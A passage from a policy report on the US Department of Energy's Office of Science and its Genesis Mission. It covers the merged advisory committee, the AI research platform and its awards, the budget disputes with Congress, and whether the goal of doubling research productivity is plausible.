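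Gil's division between basic research and industry works better for fusion than for AI. A fusion experiment and a commercial power plant are different projects. With AI, a university chemist and a company can both use the same supercomputers, data and foundation models. A second AI office was therefore more likely to compete with ASCR.

The Office of Science stayed together in the following months. Soon after the hearing, DOE decided to move only two fusion programs, both of which support work with private companies. The chart that Kung and Fontaine sent to staff in March 2026 still included Fusion Energy Sciences, and McKenzie could not determine whether any of its programs had left. Congress may still transfer all of them through a bipartisan bill. The biggest change in March was within the office, which merged its high energy physics and nuclear physics programs, separate since the early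 2000s. ASCR remained in place and got a permanent head in April.

The fear that DOE would sideline the Office of Science is better supported. The office still has no director to argue for it, and the administration has asked Congress to give the new AI office more money than ASCR receives.

### One advisory committee in place of six

In early August 2025, more than a month before Gil's confirmation, DOE also ended the Office of Science's six advisory committees, one for each major field. Trump had told agencies in February to get rid of advisory committees that no law required. On 30 September, DOE announced a single replacement, which Gil said would let the office adapt faster and deal with research that crosses disciplines (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*). The White House therefore caused the closures, but Gil chose the new committee's members.

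One of the six was ASCAC, the computing committee, which dated from 1999 and had heard Stevens present the laboratories' AI plan. The new committee has to cover computing along with every other field.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Members of the Office of Science Advisory Committee* (2026) lists the 21 members Gil appointed. They included William Dally of Nvidia and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026). These appointments gave AI companies a direct role in advising the office. When the committee met in July, Kohli was one of two people scheduled to report on its Genesis Mission work, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Agenda Office of Science Advisory Committee* (2026).

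Other fields lost expertise. By October 2026, only eight of the committee's 22 members had served on the old committees, and none of those eight came from the nuclear science committee or the biological and environmental committee. Former advisers told Zhang (2026), in *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*, that the group did not know enough to write rigorous long-range plans. Michael Lubell, a physicist at the City College of New York, said in Physics World's *Is Donald Trump conducting a blitzkrieg on science* that a specialist in solid materials, for example, would probably know too little to advise DOE on particle physics.

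The committee's list of future facilities, published in November 2026, gave the critics a test case. It covers 16 projects through 2036, and the four most urgent follow the administration's priorities:

- more computing infrastructure for AI, including a data facility at Jefferson Lab in Virginia
- a quantum computing center for outside researchers
- a neutron source for testing fusion reactor materials
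- full AI automation of DOE's user facilities.

The committee put the Electron-Ion Collider, a large nuclear physics machine planned for Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, in the group with the longest timetable. Nuclear physicists had hoped to have it running within ten years. This looks like what the former advisers had warned about, but the committee also had a financial reason, which would have applied even if it had included more nuclear physicists. The collider's estimated cost had risen from $2.25 billion to $3.5 billion, and the committee expected the office to have only about $9 billion for all new projects over the decade, according to *时隔23年，美国能源部科学办公室迎来新任务清单* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

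## The Genesis Mission under Wright and Gil

President Trump signed the order launching the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, four days after the reorganization. He told DOE to build an "American Science and Security Platform" to connect the laboratories' supercomputers to scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. Scientists would use it to train foundation models and run AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Trump committed no money, as AIP reported, but told Kratsios, his science adviser, to work with research agencies to bring in companies.

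The order gave DOE five main deadlines:

- 23 January 2026: propose at least 20 national challenges for the mission
- 22 February: list the government computers available to it
- 24 March: choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more
- 22 July: review the laboratories' ability to run robotic experiments
- 21 August: try to show a first version of the platform working on at least one challenge.

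The platform also has to meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains. DOE must vet outside users, who have to follow privacy and export-control rules. Four months after the order, a group of DOE experts was still working out the vetting and cybersecurity plan, according to *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), DOE's slides for scientists who might apply for funding.

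Gil, the mission's new director, wrote to DOE staff and the laboratories on the day of the order. In the letter, which the Department of Energy (2025) released, he set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within ten years, and within five at the laboratories. He gave quantum computing as much weight as AI, as he had at his Senate hearing.

Gil also wanted companies involved, and called partnerships the "only path to success". The Manhattan Project had been a secret government program, he said, but private firms now carry out two-thirds of the country's $1 trillion a year in research and development. Some were building AI supercomputers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, a sum DOE could not match.

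### How the platform would work

A chemist who wanted to replace a scarce metal in a magnet would log in to the American Science Cloud, the part of the platform that stores and distributes data and models, and find measurements from several laboratories in one catalog. She would train an existing foundation model further on those measurements. An AI agent would propose new materials using the model, simulate the best ones on a DOE supercomputer, and send the most promising to a robotic laboratory to be made and tested. The results would go back into the shared data and be used to train the next version of the model. Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that DOE would build such "closed loops" between computing and the real world.

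The supercomputers are the most advanced part of the Genesis Mission. Besides the exascale machines, DOE is adding Lux at Oak Ridge, with the chipmaker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle. The laboratories announced in fall 2025 that Lux and Equinox would be running in 2026, a much shorter wait than for machines DOE buys in the usual way. The American Science Cloud builds on the integrated research infrastructure that Berhe counted among her achievements.

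Preparing the data will take longer. Gil acknowledged in November 2026 that existing datasets still needed a "huge amount of effort" to be ready for AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The quantum computers will take longer still. In September 2026, DOE launched a $215 million effort to make them useful for science by 2028, according to news items on the mission's web page, *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025).

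Career staff and laboratory scientists are building much of the mission. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Finkel, the Office of Science's lead for Genesis, and Bindu Nair, the head of Basic Energy Sciences, were running key parts of it in April 2026. Gil told the House that he and the directors of all 17 laboratories met every week to discuss the mission. Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which makes models and software for the other teams to reuse. It is unclear what part Stevens, who had championed FASST, has played in the consortium.

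### The awards

DOE announced its first $320 million in awards on 10 December 2025. Besides the $30 million for Argonne's consortium, four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud. Other awards paid for AI research in fields such as particle physics and nuclear science. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that some of these came from competitions DOE had opened in 2024, when Granholm was still Secretary.

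Part of the money was new funding from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, which had given DOE $150 million to prepare scientific data and develop AI models, and the NNSA another $115 million.

In the spring of 2026, DOE invited proposals for a further $293 million. Small teams could ask for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to show that AI improved one piece of research, and larger teams for $6 million to $15 million over three years. According to IFP, most of the money for both rounds came from DOE's regular budget, including work that the Office of Science already funded, and from the laboratories' own research funds. The totals support this, since the whole $150 million would have covered only about a quarter of the two rounds' $613 million.

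DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The department added 18 in October and gave the total as 297, although the two rounds add up to 296. Most are probably small, since $293 million would pay for fewer than 50 of the larger awards.

DOE changed its vocabulary between the July and October rounds, after Trump told federal agencies on 29 September to call all AI "super intelligence". Its October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026), presented the new awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". A graduate fellowship announced the same day was meant to produce an "SI-ready" workforce. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), noted that the legal definition of AI had not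 changed. The work seems not to have changed either, because DOE made the October awards in the same two sizes as July's and counted both rounds as a single group.

### The "$5 billion"

In July 2026, Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the mission from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes research awards, calls for proposals, datasets and research facilities in the total but gives no breakdown. DOE's two rounds of funding make up about an eighth of it. Much of the rest is probably money agencies already had or planned to spend, plus the value of data and equipment they already owned.

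The money cannot all have been new, because only Congress can provide new money and it had approved nothing close to that amount for Genesis. The administration was also asking Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, a participating agency, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator welcomed DOE's $293 million call but worried about that cut.

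By November, companies' commitments had reached $2.5 billion, mostly in services such as computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge for use). Their value to DOE depends on how the companies price their own products. About 70 organizations had joined the mission's consortium for partners, up from about 40 in July. Gil was pleased with the response, but he told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

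### The dispute over the budget

The administration asked Congress to cut the Office of Science's budget by 14% in fiscal 2026 and 13% in fiscal 2027. The table combines figures from the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* with figures from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It excludes the one-time funding from the 2021 and 2025 laws.

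| | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $8.24 billion | About $7.1 billion | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.53 billion |
| ASCR | $1.036 billion | $1.016 billion | $1.116 billion | $1.104 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Biological and environmental research | $870 million | $395 million | $854 million | $396 million | $800 million |

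ASCR's budget growth under Wright came from Congress. In both years, the administration requested less for ASCR than Congress had provided the year before. In 2026, Congress raised ASCR's budget by 8% after the administration had asked for a 2% cut.

Most of the $1.2 billion that the administration requested for Gil's new AI office in fiscal 2027 was for running Lux, Equinox and Solstice and upgrading the laboratories that house them. The House committee's staff wrote that this money had been taken from the Office of Science. Zhang reported that it would come from hydrogen projects funded by the 2021 infrastructure law. Zhang's account is more likely, because the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that the request drew on $4.9 billion in unspent money from that law.

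The effect on research would have been much the same. The Office of Science would have lost $1.11 billion while the new office gained $1.2 billion, so the total for the offices under Gil would have risen slightly, to $8.38 billion. The hydrogen money could be spent only once, so DOE would have had to find another way to pay for running the computers later.

Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. House appropriators said they supported Genesis but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. A Senate draft released in November allowed up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Congress had not agreed on a final amount by early December, and DOE was operating under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

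In his November 2026 interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as diverting. DOE can pay for Genesis projects from a program's existing research budget without moving money out of that program, but the program then has less money for other work.

The particle physics and nuclear physics programs, for example, sponsored topics in the 2026 call, including the use of AI to find quantum algorithms for nuclear physics. Physicists whose work does not involve AI could not compete for that money. Universities were at a disadvantage for the larger awards because, according to slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, each team had to include a national laboratory and a company but did not need a university. It is unclear how much money has shifted this way.

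Many of those worried about research funding also support the mission. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, was enthusiastic about Genesis at the December hearing but warned that the administration's cuts to DOE would harm the mission. Cogliani and Walter made core research their top priority for fiscal 2028 and asked for $400 million more for it. They also asked for an extra $600 million for national missions, including Genesis.

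### Nuclear weapons and AI safety

DOE announced 26 national challenges in February 2026. It opened 17 of them to applicants in the $293 million call and said the NNSA would handle the "security-focused" ones separately. National security could therefore account for up to nine of the 26, or about a third. The share may be lower, because some of the nine also have civilian uses. Digitizing eight decades of nuclear research, for example, could help reactor designers as well as weapons scientists.

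The White House named 18 challenges in July, after health, transportation and other agencies had joined. Three were about nuclear weapons or nuclear forensics:

- designing and testing weapon components faster
- developing materials for the nuclear arsenal
- tracing nuclear material, or debris from a detonation, to its source.

A fourth was about detecting biological threats. Weapons work may be more important than the number of challenges suggests, since the NNSA received $115 million of the $265 million for AI in the 2025 law. The agency has also deployed an OpenAI model on classified systems.

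AI safety gets much less attention in the mission's public documents than it did in the plans for FASST. The model consortium has a team for "Safety and Security" and another for evaluating models, and the 2026 call included cybersecurity for research that uses AI. But Gil did not discuss the risk that AI systems might behave in unintended ways, either in his launch letter or in his written testimony to the House, whereas FASST's planners had made research on that problem one of their aims.

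The problem is arguably more pressing for Genesis, which depends on agents that can run experiments with little supervision. Another consortium team works on "AI Self Improvement". This probably means models that learn from each round of results rather than AI that designs its own successors, but DOE's description is too brief to be sure.

### Doubling research productivity

Research productivity would have to grow by about 7% a year to double in ten years, and by about 15% a year to meet the laboratories' five-year goal. When House members asked Gil in December 2025 how he would judge the mission, he named four measures: AI computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists were using them.

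None of these is a measure of research productivity. Computers, data and capable models are inputs to research, and their wide use does not prove that scientists are discovering more. The White House describes the goal as doubling the country's "R&D output", which is easier than doubling productivity because output can also rise with spending.

Gil told the committee that AI could speed up work by 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times. Gains that large usually apply to one step of a project. If simulation takes a tenth of a chemist's time on a project, making it 1,000 times faster shortens the project by only about a tenth. The rest goes to work such as making samples and checking results, which is why the robotic laboratories matter so much to the plan.

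The small awards may provide better evidence. Each team has to measure whether AI improved its research, and DOE decides after six to nine months whether the team can move on to a larger award. But the teams have an incentive to report success. DOE also provisionally set the deadline for their follow-on proposals at 17 December 2026, less than five months after it chose the first projects.

The results so far are mainly new tools. Gil said in December 2025 that DOE had built systems in which supercomputers ran experiments and adjusted them based on the results. That month, Wright opened a laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that can run experiments on microbes automatically. Wilkinson reported that DOE had also unveiled the platform by the mission's first anniversary. Some of the most striking numbers are still targets, such as making planning decisions for the electric grid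 20 to 100 times faster. The nine-month projects chosen in July will not finish before the spring of 2027.
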